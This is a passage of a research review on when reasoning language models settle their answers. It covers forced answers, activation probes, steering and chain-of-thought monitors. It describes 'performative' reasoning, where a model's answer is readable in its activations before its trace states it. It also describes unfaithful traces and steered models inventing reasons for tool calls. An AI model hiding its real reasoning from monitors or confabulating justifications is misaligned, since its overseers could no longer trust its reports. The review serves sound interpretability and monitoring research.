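Forcing an answer after every sentence is too slow for routine use, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes on MATH-500 to recognise the three stages from activations. These probes learn how much weight to give each of the most recent sentences. Scalena and colleagues tested them on held-out MATH-500 problems and on the other three datasets. A probe signalled the boundary when it predicted "final guess" twice in a row.

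For gpt-oss-20b, the probe signalled at the boundary or shortly after it in 92% of MATH-500 traces and too early in 6%. On the other datasets, those rates were 69–97% and 3–20%. For Gemma 4, the main results give a detection rate of 62% on MATH-500, but the appendix gives 95% for what seems to be the same probe. The labels came from forced answers, so a good score means the probe can predict the answer the model would give if stopped, but it isn't independent evidence that the model had decided.

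Early exit, which means stopping the reasoning when the probe signals, is a practical check. On MATH-500, stopping after a single "final guess" prediction let gpt-oss-20b skip 39% of its reasoning tokens and keep 89% of its full accuracy. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. On the logic puzzles, early exit saved only 6%, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. If nothing after the boundary mattered, stopping exactly there would not reduce accuracy, so the loss presumably comes from stopping too early.

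Datta and colleagues trained a simpler probe to predict whether the current answer would match the final one. Stopping early with this probe saved Qwen3-4B around 500 tokens per query and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, whereas stopping at random lost 4.5 points on multiple choice for a similar saving. They also claim a loss of roughly 4% on maths at 1,000 tokens saved, but their detailed results don't support this, listing a 19-point loss for that probe at 1,048 tokens.

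### What a stable answer leaves open

*Drop the Act* (2026) uses forced answers to measure whether a model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, and treats whether the written steps caused the answer as a separate question. The distinction is needed because a forced answer comes from an off-policy input, in which the reasoning ends where the model would have written another sentence. The answer may be a guess that the model produces only because it has to answer. The model also gets a little more computation while it processes the prefix, as Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Theater* when they compare forced answers with probes.

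Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested for such guesses by putting two differently worded prefixes after the same cut. The two prefixes produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. They were correct almost equally often, so the disagreement wasn't simply due to one defective wording. If the model had already held an answer at the early cuts, both prefixes should usually have drawn it out. An experimenter can't detect this problem with only one prefix, and adding a second is worthwhile and takes little extra effort.

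A model can give the same forced answer at several cuts in a row and still change it later. On one MATH-500 problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 37 at ten consecutive cuts before reaching the correct answer, 46. Mo and colleagues followed 1,500 traces from this model, and in 736 of them the forced answer stayed the same for a while before the model abandoned it. Of those traces, 84% still ended with the correct answer.

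Two annotators also read 134 cases in which repeated forced answers had agreed on a wrong value. They judged that the model had settled on that value in only 25% of the cases, that it had not settled on any answer in 57%, and that the other 19% were artefacts of the answer format. These cases came from a single run with a short limit on reasoning, where unfinished answers are especially common.

Requiring more matching answers in a row before stopping helps up to a point. When Mo and colleagues required 12, 10.6% of stops still gave an answer that the model would later have changed. Of those 216 stops, 155 prevented the model from correcting a wrong answer, and only 16 kept a right answer that it would have changed to a wrong one. Requiring 24 matching answers reduced the share of such stops to 7%, and requiring 30 reduced it no further.

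Confidence was a better guide to when to stop than agreement. DEER waits for a natural break in the reasoning and stops if the model gives its trial answer a high enough probability. At a 28% saving in tokens, DEER lost 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the best rule based on agreement lost 6.0. Experimenters should therefore record the probability of each forced answer as well as the answer.

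#### The advantage of hindsight

Published figures for how much reasoning follows a model's last change of answer all rely on knowing how the trace ended. Lorup forced an answer every 2,048 tokens and found that 54% of Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning on a hard set of problems came after its answer had settled, and 64% on a broader set. Stopping at the point where each answer settled would have left every answer unchanged. Lorup then tried a rule that used only the forced answers so far, stopping the model once three in a row agreed. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points on the hard set and 2.4 on the broader one.

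Lorup regards the 54% and 64% as underestimates, because an answer may settle up to 2,048 tokens before the reading that first shows it. But readings so far apart also miss any answer that changes and then reverts between them, which would make the figures too high.

A long final stretch without a switch is weaker evidence of a fixed answer than it looks, because the text after the last switch contains no switches by definition. If a model had a constant 5% chance of changing its answer after each sentence, it would never become more settled, yet in traces of 40 sentences, about 17 would follow the last switch on average. Real models probably do settle, since the disagreement between Mo and colleagues' two prefixes shrank so much as the traces went on, but the length of the last stretch can't establish this by itself.

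A better test compares stopping when the model's answer seems settled with letting it continue from that point. In *VERS* (2026), a model reasoned until its forced answer had settled, after a median of about 540 tokens. From the same text, it then either stopped reasoning and wrote an answer, or continued reasoning for another 2,388 tokens on average. Accuracy was 53.2% when it continued and 49.4% when it stopped. Where the settled answer was wrong, stopping lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. The extra reasoning brought only a small gain for its length, but it corrected some answers that had seemed settled.

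## Reading and steering the answer before the first reasoning token

A model's first forced answer may be only a guess. A probe on activations from before the first reasoning token avoids this problem because the model reasons and answers without interruption. The probe predicts the answer well on many simple questions, but showing that those activations determine the answer has been much harder.

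### Training the probe

The procedure below comes from *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the first version of a paper later retitled *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. It suits any question with two possible answers.

1. Write a prompt that always ends in the same way. Theirs had four worked examples, the question, two options marked A and B, some instructions, and the words "Let's think step by step:". The colon is the last token before the trace.
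2. Let the model reason and answer 1,000 questions, and set aside replies that contain no readable answer.
3. Record the activations at the colon, at every layer.
4. Label each record with the answer the model went on to give, whether or not it was correct.
5. For 500 of the questions, average the activations that came before a "yes", average those that came before a "no", and subtract the second average from the first.
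6. Score each of the other 500 questions by how closely its activations point in the resulting direction.

In symbols, if $\mu_{yes}$ and $\mu_{no}$ are the two averages at one layer and $x$ is the activation for a new question, then

$$w = \mu_{yes} - \mu_{no}, \qquad s(x) = \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}.$$

The direction $w$ is the whole probe, called a difference-of-means probe. The score $s$ is the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $w$, and it runs from −1 to 1. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they contained only two. If the average before "yes" is (3, 1) and the average before "no" is (1, 2), then $w$ is their difference, (2, −1). A new question with activations (4, 1) scores 0.76, and one with (1, 3) scores −0.14.

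The labels must be the model's own answers because the probe is meant to predict what the model will do. A probe trained on the correct answers might instead detect which statements are true, and it would still score well on any model that is usually right. Cox and colleagues also randomised which option was A, so that a preference for one letter could not be mistaken for an early decision to answer "yes".

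They chose the layer with the highest AUC on the same 500 questions used for the published score. Picking the best of many layers inflates the score a little, which hardly matters at 0.99 but could at 0.69. An experimenter with enough questions should choose the layer on a third set.

### Which answers the probe predicts

Cox and colleagues used four tasks to test two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. All five are instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests but not to reason at length. In Anachronisms, the model judges whether a sentence about a historical event contains something from the wrong period. In Social Chemistry, it judges whether an action is acceptable, and in Sports Understanding, whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. In Logical Deduction, it reads a short description of an ordering, such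 as the order of three books on a shelf, and judges a statement about it.

The table gives the range across the five models, except for the gain in accuracy, which is their average.

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gained by writing a trace (points) | Answers changed by deleting the trace (%) | Answers changed by a misleading trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
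| Social Chemistry | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sports Understanding | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical Deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

These figures only weakly support the idea that the probes do worst where traces help most. Traces helped almost as much on sports as on logic, but the probes did far better on sports.

Within Logical Deduction, the relation is reversed. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from its traces and had the highest AUC, 0.88, whereas Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest, 0.69. The smaller model was right only about 62% of the time with or without a trace, so many of its answers may have been close to guesses, which no probe can predict. A low AUC can therefore mean that a model decides late or that its answers are erratic. Running each question several times would help distinguish these cases, because a model that decides late but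 reliably will give the same answer each time.

#### Removing and replacing the trace

Cox and colleagues also ran two behavioural tests, each on 50 correct answers per model and task. The first test replaced the reasoning with "..." and a phrase introducing the answer. The second tried to mislead the model by having GPT-5 change as few words of the reasoning as possible so that it implied the opposite answer. GPT-5 first cut any sentence that stated the answer, so the model could not copy it.

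Cox and colleagues conclude that the answers were not very sensitive to the trace. The deletion results mostly support this conclusion, but the misleading-trace results do not. On Anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, a misleading trace changed more than half of every model's answers. An appendix more accurately describes the answer as formed before the reasoning "but held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn it. A model would rarely write a misleading trace unprompted, so the test shows only that the early answer could change, not that it often does.

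The deletion figures for Logical Deduction look too low. Qwen 2.5 3B was right 83.2% of the time with a trace and 72.4% when told to answer without one, so at least 13% of its correct answers should have depended on the trace. Yet deleting the trace changed none of the 50 answers tested. Cox and colleagues suggest that the deletion test may have made the questions easier because its prompt kept the reasoning in the worked examples, while the prompt telling the model to answer without a trace left that reasoning out. Experimenters who want to know what a model can do without reasoning should try both kinds of prompt.

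### Pushing the model along the probe's direction

To find out whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations at the probe's layer,

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w,$$

for every token $t$ after the prompt. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and its sign decides whether the push is towards "yes" or "no". They used only questions the model had answered correctly, pushed it towards the wrong answer, and raised the strength in steps of 2 up to 20. For comparison, they pushed with random directions of the same length at right angles to the probe's.

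Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than steering along random directions for every model and task. This gap, measured at the same steering strength, is better evidence than the flip rate of over 50% that the first version of the paper highlights. A model too disrupted to follow the question will guess, and on a two-way question a guess differs from the original answer half the time. The flip rate for random directions leveled off at about 50%. The gap was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B because random steering had less effect on them.

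Strong steering also produced more replies with no readable answer. The flip rates exclude those replies, so at high strengths they describe only the runs that still gave a readable answer.

#### What the steered models wrote

When steering changed an answer, Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge whether the premises in the trace were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. They call it confabulation when false premises support the answer. In a question about a golf tournament, for example, the prompt stated that Mel finished above Ada, but the steered model reversed the order and concluded that Ada came first. In non-entailment, the premises are true but don't support the answer. For example, a model repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

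They argue that confabulation is evidence against general disruption, because a disrupted model would be unlikely to produce falsehoods that support the required answer. The argument is stronger for flips from implausible to plausible, which require the model to invent facts that fit together, than for flips in the other direction, where denying almost any fact in the sentence is enough.

Many of the traces, though, had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow. Cox and colleagues had the judge classify a random sample of 200 traces twice. In the first round, it labeled 108 as having both faults, 47 as confabulations, 40 as non-entailments and 5 as sound arguments. The combination of faults became more common as the steering grew stronger. The judge gave the same label in the second round 81.5% of the time, which is consistent enough to trust the rough proportions, so general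 disruption must explain a good part of the flips.

#### The state the steering left alone

The steering began with the first token after the colon, so it did not change the activations that the probe had read. The flipped answers therefore did not result from a change in the pre-trace state.

Cox and colleagues argued in the first version that non-entailment shows that the answer bypasses the written reasoning, since the premises stay correct while the verdict changes. But the steering was still on when the model wrote its verdict, and could have changed "yes" to "no" at that point. They also looked up which words each direction makes more likely. Much of the output was unintelligible, but for Anachronisms it included "impossible", and for Social Chemistry "inappropriate" and "unacceptable". A constant push towards "impossible" could change both the premises and the verdict even if the model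 had not chosen an answer beforehand.

Cox and colleagues narrowed their claims accordingly. In the first version, they wrote that models "often determine their answer before generating CoT" and that the probes plausibly recover a causal representation of that answer. In the revised version, they claim only that the direction is available early and affects the answer. The abstract on the website of the ICML machine-learning conference still has the old title and the claim about flipping over half the answers.

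A better experiment would steer the model at the end of the prompt, during the trace, and at the answer in separate runs. If steering only at the end of the prompt flipped the answer, the model's state before the trace would have influenced the answer. The experimenter would still need to test whether that influence passed through the trace.

### Changing only the early state

An earlier study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* by Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), used a similar design. They gave models small chains of sums, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, A = ?", and had them write out the steps. They trained a separate probe for each variable at every token and layer, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing.

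In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes could read B, which takes one sum to compute, with 99.7% accuracy before the trace began. For A, which takes two sums, the best accuracy before the trace was 54.7%, and it rose to 100% while the model wrote. For a variable that took three sums, accuracy before the trace was 25.1%. The other models tested on two-sum problems showed a similar pattern, although in the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, the probes could read B with only 86.5% accuracy before the trace.

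Some problems included a variable that the answer did not depend on. Qwen2.5-7B also computed this variable's value, and the probes read it with 99.1% accuracy. A value can therefore be readable in a model's activations without contributing to its answer.

Kudo and colleagues tested whether the activations influence the answer by using activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. They made a copy of each problem with a different last digit, so that B = 2 + 4 might become B = 2 + 3. They then transplanted the copy's activations at the end of that equation into the original run, and edited nothing after the prompt. In all 2,000 problems, Qwen2.5-7B gave the copy's answer, which in this example is 6 instead of 7. Transplants at later prompt tokens, where the probes did badly, changed no answers.

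They then repeated the successful transplant but supplied the written steps from the original problem, with B = 2 + 4. Every answer now followed the written steps, even though these conflicted with the early state. So the early state had affected the answer by affecting what the model wrote.

On these sums, a pre-trace probe for B scores almost perfectly and an edit to the early activations changes every final answer, yet the early activations still influence the answer through the written steps. Someone who saw only the first two results could easily have called the trace post-hoc. Steering during generation could not have revealed the role of the written steps, because it mixes the early state, the trace and the answer.

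The transplant may have carried more than the value of B, because the edited positions seem to include the last digit of the equation. The model may have picked up the digit 3 as well as the sum, or instead of it. The patching experiment also covers only one model and one kind of toy problem, with traces that spell out every step. Longer reasoning in ordinary language gives an early answer more ways to persist without appearing in the text.

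### Deciding whether to call a tool

A model's actions give an overseer more reason to worry than its answers to sports trivia. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied how two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call a tool. Each question in the main benchmark, When2Call, contains a request and a list of tools, and the right response may be to call one, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. The second benchmark, BFCL, mixes simple requests with requests that none of the tools can handle.

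Probes at the last token before the reasoning trace predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.90 in the fourth. These scores need a text-only baseline because When2Call's tool list is sometimes empty, and a probe that detected an empty list would often be right.

The AUC dropped at a point about 5% of the way into the trace and returned almost to 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces some uncertainty. But they trained a separate probe at each position, and the activations at an early word of the trace may mostly encode the next few words, so the decision could be harder for a probe to read there even if it is just as settled.

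The prediction made before the trace agreed with the one made at its end more than 80% of the time. Two unrelated yes-or-no predictions would agree about half the time, so this is a strong link. In the remaining cases, which may be nearly one in five, either the model's answer changed during the trace or the early probe was wrong.

#### Steering with and without a trace

Like Cox and colleagues, Esakkiraja and colleagues built their steering direction from the difference between two averages. They applied it both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote, so the edit covered the pre-trace state and everything after it. The table shows how many decisions changed at the strongest setting, out of 100 in each direction. GLM-Z1-9B has no non-reasoning mode in their setup.

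| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented, with trace (%) | Without trace (%) | Tool calls induced, with trace (%) | Without trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 18 | 62 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 20 | 53 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | – | 21 | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | – | 79 | – |

As a control, they steered with a direction from another task that separates true from false statements, and it changed no decisions. This is a stricter test than a random direction because the model presumably uses this one for something. The effect is therefore specific to tool calling and not a by-product of disturbing the model.

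In Qwen3-4B, steering worked better when the model wrote a trace in all four comparisons, and in three of them it worked roughly twice as well or more. If the early state fixed the decision and the trace had no effect on it, steering should work about as well without a trace, so the columns without a trace are harder to reconcile with a decision fixed in advance. The trace may have passed on or amplified the effect of steering, or the effect may have built up because the steering acted on more tokens. In either case, much of what changed the decision happened after the reasoning had begun.

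#### How the models justified the change

GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each steered response with the normal one and assigned the difference to one of six categories. They chose the same category for 62% to 93% of pairs. Esakkiraja and colleagues compare this with a chance rate of 1 in 36, but that is the chance that two random judges agree on one particular category. The chance that they agree on any of the six is 1 in 6, and the observed agreement is still well above that.

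When steering induced a tool call, the models often made up a reason for it. Of the 58 induced calls by Qwen3-4B on When2Call that both judges classified the same way, 53 relied on invented facts, settings or intentions. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool controlled the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music, but with steering it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

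Among the prevented calls on the same benchmark, the judges agreed on how to classify 27, and 18 of those involved much more hedging and re-evaluation. Doubt is enough to hold back a call, without the justification needed to make one that doesn't fit the request. For example, one model had been about to search for a hair salon in Pleasanton, but then questioned whether the city needed a state and asked the user for more detail.

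Steering often lengthened the reasoning even when it failed to change the decision. On When2Call, Qwen3-4B's average trace grew from 208 to 477 tokens in cases where it made the tool call despite the steering. A long trace therefore doesn't show that the decision was still open.

#### Two results for gpt-oss-20b

Both teams also examined the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict its tool decisions accurately before the trace began, although the early predictions agreed less often with the final ones than in their two main models. Cox and colleagues report in an appendix that their probes passed an AUC of 0.9 only on Anachronisms. On the other tasks, the probes did considerably worse than in the instruction-tuned models. Steering flipped few answers, hardly more than random directions did, even on Anachronisms.

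Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models settle most answers in the trace, because training rewards them for reasoning that leads to correct answers. The probe scores give this some support. The steering result gives less, because the technique may have failed. gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each token passes through only some parts of the network. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because they thought such a model needed a different method. Cox and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may not be strong enough to control reasoning models.

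### Multiple-choice options and forecasts

A model may judge an answer before it reaches the end of the prompt. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, identifies a direction in the model's activations that represents how correct the model judges each option to be. This direction appears in the last few tokens of the option and in the delimiter that follows. Steering with it made models from three families invent reasoning for the option it favoured. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on multi-step mathematics, which matches Kudo and colleagues' findings on sums.

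A probe that reads only the last token of the prompt could miss what the model has stored at the tokens beside each option. An attention probe over the whole prompt might find it. Those tokens all come before the reasoning trace, so an experimenter could also edit them alone, without intervening while the model writes.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim about reasoning models in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They studied models trained to predict news events from retrieved articles, and concluded that forecasts are "largely fixed before reasoning begins". The paper is mostly about probes, but this conclusion comes from forced answers. They made a 32-billion-parameter model answer immediately and compared that answer with the one it gave most often after reasoning. The two matched on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two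 later sets.

The questions are open-ended, so these rates are far above chance, but "largely fixed" is still generous when a third or more of the forecasts differ. The rates should be compared with how often a single finished run matches the model's most frequent answer. If that were 70%, the forced answers would match about as often as a finished run does, and if it were 95%, the reasoning would be changing many forecasts. Some of the early answers may also come directly from the articles, since forecasts were most accurate when the correct answer appeared in the prompt.

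Sarfati and colleagues have better support for a narrower claim, that reasoning adds little on many of these questions. They measured how much the forced answers to each question varied and used that to decide which questions the model should reason about. This saved 30–47% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. They also found that reasoning slightly raised overall accuracy and helped the model choose among candidates that had already appeared among the forced answers.

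Sarfati and colleagues' probes pool activations from the trace, in a related model with 8 billion parameters, and estimate whether the forecast is correct. When the researchers removed an influential article from the prompt, the size of the change in the forecast correlated at 0.57 with the change in the probes' output and at only 0.22 with the change in the written reasoning. In 23% of the cases where an article mattered most, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not reflect the change, which is a failure of faithfulness. Because the probes use activations from the whole trace, they cannot show whether the model had made its forecast before it began to write.

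## Tracking the answer inside the model while it reasons

A pre-trace probe takes a single reading. To see when an answer forms or changes, an experimenter needs a reading at every point of the trace, and the probe must work as well at the ten-thousandth token as at the tenth. Probes that read only one token do this badly, so some researchers now use probes that read all the text so far.

### Why one token is not enough

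Cox and colleagues always probed the same token, the colon before the trace, so their probe could rely on whatever information the model stores there. A probe that reads the latest token during the trace may land on a comma, a digit or half of a chemical name. The best evidence about the answer may be hundreds of tokens back, where the model can still use it but the probe doesn't read it.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues compared linear and attention probes on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. They trained the probes to predict which of four options the model would finally choose, and averaged the accuracy over all positions in each trace. A linear probe on single tokens scored 31.85%, little better than guessing, while an attention probe scored 87.98%. They trained both probes with settings tuned for the attention probe, whose accuracy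 fell to about 25.5% at a learning rate a hundred times lower. The linear probe might therefore do better with its own settings, though probably not by enough to close the 56-point gap.

An attention probe scores every token for relevance and takes a weighted average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives a general formula. In its simplest form, with one set of weights and a separate score for each answer option $c$, it becomes

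$$s_c = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \,(v_c \cdot x_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot x_k}}.$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ of a text with $n$ tokens. The probe learns the vector $q$, which determines how much weight each token gets, and the vectors $v_c$, which determine what each token contributes to each option's score. Suppose a text has three tokens whose activations have products of 0, 0 and 3 with $q$. Their weights are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91. If their contributions to option B are −1, 0 and 2, the score for B is 1.77, whereas a plain average would give 0.33. *ReLope* (2026), which uses the same kind of pooling for a different task, starts $q$ near zero, so the probe begins with almost a plain average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily.

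Boppana and colleagues cut each training trace at random points and trained the probe to predict the final answer from the text before the cut, so that it would work at any length. A probe trained only on complete traces could learn to rely on the sentence that states the answer, which most prefixes don't yet contain.

Pooling also makes the probe more powerful, so the probe might combine clues that the model had not combined. Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training an identical probe on random labels, and that probe scored 28.24%. But even a powerful probe can't predict random labels for questions it has never seen, so the low score doesn't show that the real probe only reads out what the model has computed.

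### Three readings at every point

Boppana and colleagues compared R1 with GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps. The team trained the probes only on MMLU-Redux, tested them on 528 other questions from that set, and applied them unchanged to 157 GPQA-Diamond questions.

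At each step of a reasoning trace, the researchers recorded the probe's prediction, a forced answer, and the prediction of a chain-of-thought monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given the question and the trace so far and asked to infer which option the model would finally choose.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. The probes did better than chance even while the model was still processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, all three readings started out much less accurate and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues understate R1's early results when they describe this starting point as around chance. Their appendix shows that the probe and the forced answer were both wrong at the start on about 40% of the questions, so at least one was right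 on the other 60%. Two readings at chance could cover at most about 50% of the questions, and only if they were never right on the same one.

#### The performativity rate

To measure the contrast, Boppana and colleagues divided each trace into twenty equal parts, smoothed the accuracy curves, and compared how steeply the probe's and monitor's curves rose in each part. They call the average difference the performativity rate. They also calculated it using forced answers instead of the probe.

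| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate near zero means each stretch of text adds about as much to the monitor's accuracy as to the probe's. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning with a rate near zero "genuine" and reasoning with a high rate "performative".

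The rate depends on how fast the probe's and monitor's accuracies rise, not on how high they are. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over the trace and the monitor's from 30% to 95%. The monitor gains 65 points and the probe 15, and the difference of 50 points gives a rate of 0.50 over the whole trace. If the probe instead rises from 60% to 90% and the monitor from 30% to 60%, the rate is zero, although the probe is 30 points ahead throughout. R1's rate of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore doesn't mean that the monitor was as accurate as the probe. Boppana and colleagues report that the probe and the forced answer stayed ahead of the monitor there.

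### What the gap between probe and monitor measures

The size of the gap depends partly on the monitor's instructions. Gemini was instructed not to solve the question itself, to treat discussion of an option as neutral, and to choose caution over guessing too early by replying "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference. The probe always has to output an option, so its prediction counts as correct even if it only slightly favors an option that turns out to be right.

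In an invented example, the probe correctly predicts the model's final option at a given point in 55 of 100 traces. At the same point, the monitor answers "N/A" in 80 traces and is right in 18 of the other 20. If "N/A" counts as a miss, the monitor trails the probe by 37 points, even though 90% of the answers it gave were right. Prompting the monitor to guess more often would shrink the gap without any change in the model or its traces. The comparison would be fairer if the monitor gave a probability for every option, as the probe does.

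The probe was also trained on thousands of traces labelled with their outcomes, while the monitor has only its prompt. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks in analysing reasoning traces, such as predicting a model's future actions. Trained probes often beat a prompted language model on these tasks, but so did simple classifiers that count words. A probe's advantage over a monitor can therefore come from its training as much as from its access to activations. An experimenter could separate the two effects by training a text classifier on the same prefixes and labels as the probe.

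The accuracy of text monitors also depends on how openly the model writes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes further training that makes traces easier to monitor. After this training, text monitors came close to the accuracy a probe had reached on the original model, although a probe on the newly trained model still did best. That work concerns safety-relevant information in general, not answers to exam questions, but the same should hold for a model that states early which option it favours.

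In the gap that remains, the model has a likely answer that it has not yet written in the trace. "Performative" is a loaded word for this because it implies pretence. One of R1's traces does seem to fit the word. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe stayed above 90% for the same option from the first step. But a person who is 90% sure of an answer may sensibly check it without pretending.

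The checking can also change the answer. On a question about printing an item from a tuple in Python 3, the probe's confidence in the option that would be right in Python 2 rose to 90% as R1 went through the choices. At step 38 the difference between the two versions came up in the trace, and both the trace and the probe switched answers. Boppana and colleagues found the probe's confidence well calibrated for R1, so about one in ten predictions made at 90% confidence should be wrong, possibly because later reasoning changes the answer.

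Boppana and colleagues offer a milder explanation. Training rewards reasoning models mainly for correct answers, not for being brief or stating a view early, so a monitor often can't rely on them to communicate helpfully. A model could therefore settle on an answer early and not say so, without intending to mislead.

### Backtracking and early exit

If the model writes "wait" or "actually" while the probe's confidence stays steady, the doubt looks more like a habit of style. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation. In the 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout, R1 averaged 0.020 such steps per reasoning step, compared with 0.045 in the other traces. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096.

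So expressions of doubt are about twice as common where the probe's confidence is lower. The abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe is much stronger than these figures support, because the model still reconsiders fairly regularly when its answer is stable.

The timing within a trace is even less clear. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a 20-point shift in the probe as in other ten-step stretches. This pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, differed for GPT-OSS, and changed with the window length and the minimum size of a shift.

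Boppana and colleagues also stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident enough, and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, a 95% confidence threshold saved 68% of R1's tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved 50% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. The *Reasoning Theater* announcement by Goodfire, the company where most of the team works, reports up to 68%.

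By the performativity rate, R1's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond counts as genuine because the probe and the monitor improved together, yet half of that reasoning could be cut with little loss. These results can both hold because the two measures address different things. The monitor may improve as fast as the probe through the first half of a trace, and the second half may then add little for either of them.

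### When a precise answer becomes readable

On multiple-choice questions, a model can favour an option before it has worked anything out. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) included tasks where this is much harder. They trained a small adapter to predict the final answer from the activations at a single token, and applied it along reasoning traces for 12 tasks. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on those tasks.

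In the Parity task, the model counts how often a digit occurs in a sequence and says whether the total is even or odd. Each occurrence reverses the answer, so a partial count does not reveal it. Just before the model counted the last digit, the probe gave the final answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. Just after, it gave 0.97 in the smaller model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. In another task, the model traces links between points to determine whether two of them are connected. There, the probe could read the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

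On MMLU and commonsense questions, the probe detected a signal within the first few tokens, which Xu and colleagues call a coarse gist. They argue that the signal doesn't come from a precise plan, because on almost all the tasks the best early probe was less accurate than the same model answering without a reasoning trace.

This argument is weaker than the one from Parity because their probe reads one token at a time, and *Reasoning Theater* shows how much such a probe can miss. The model may have had a better answer than the probe could extract. That explanation is hard to defend for Parity, where the models also did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. Two quite different methods found no early answer there, so there probably was none.

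A sudden late rise also needs some care, because Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) show in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe may pick up the word the model is about to write.

A small forum study of such belief states ran into the same difficulty. It used linear probes on Gemma 3 27B to predict which of two options was correct in 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The probes' accuracy stayed near chance until about 40 tokens before the end of the reasoning traces, which averaged 260 tokens, and matched the model's own accuracy only in the last ten tokens. The model may have worked out its answers late, or single-token probes trained on few questions may have missed them earlier. The probes' labels were also the correct answers rather than the model's own answers, which differed about 14% of the time.

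Activations at a single token can carry more information than these probes found. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes copying activations from one token of a reasoning trace into a run where the model had to answer an arithmetic problem immediately. The model then often answered correctly, even when the original trace had ended in a wrong answer. In those cases, the activations held enough information to solve the problem, but that information can't have been a decision the model had already made, because the model went on to answer differently.

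### Task difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues conclude that difficulty largely determines how early an answer is readable, but *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* finds that model family matters more. Gemma 4 reached its commitment boundary much earlier in the trace than gpt-oss-20b, regardless of the task.

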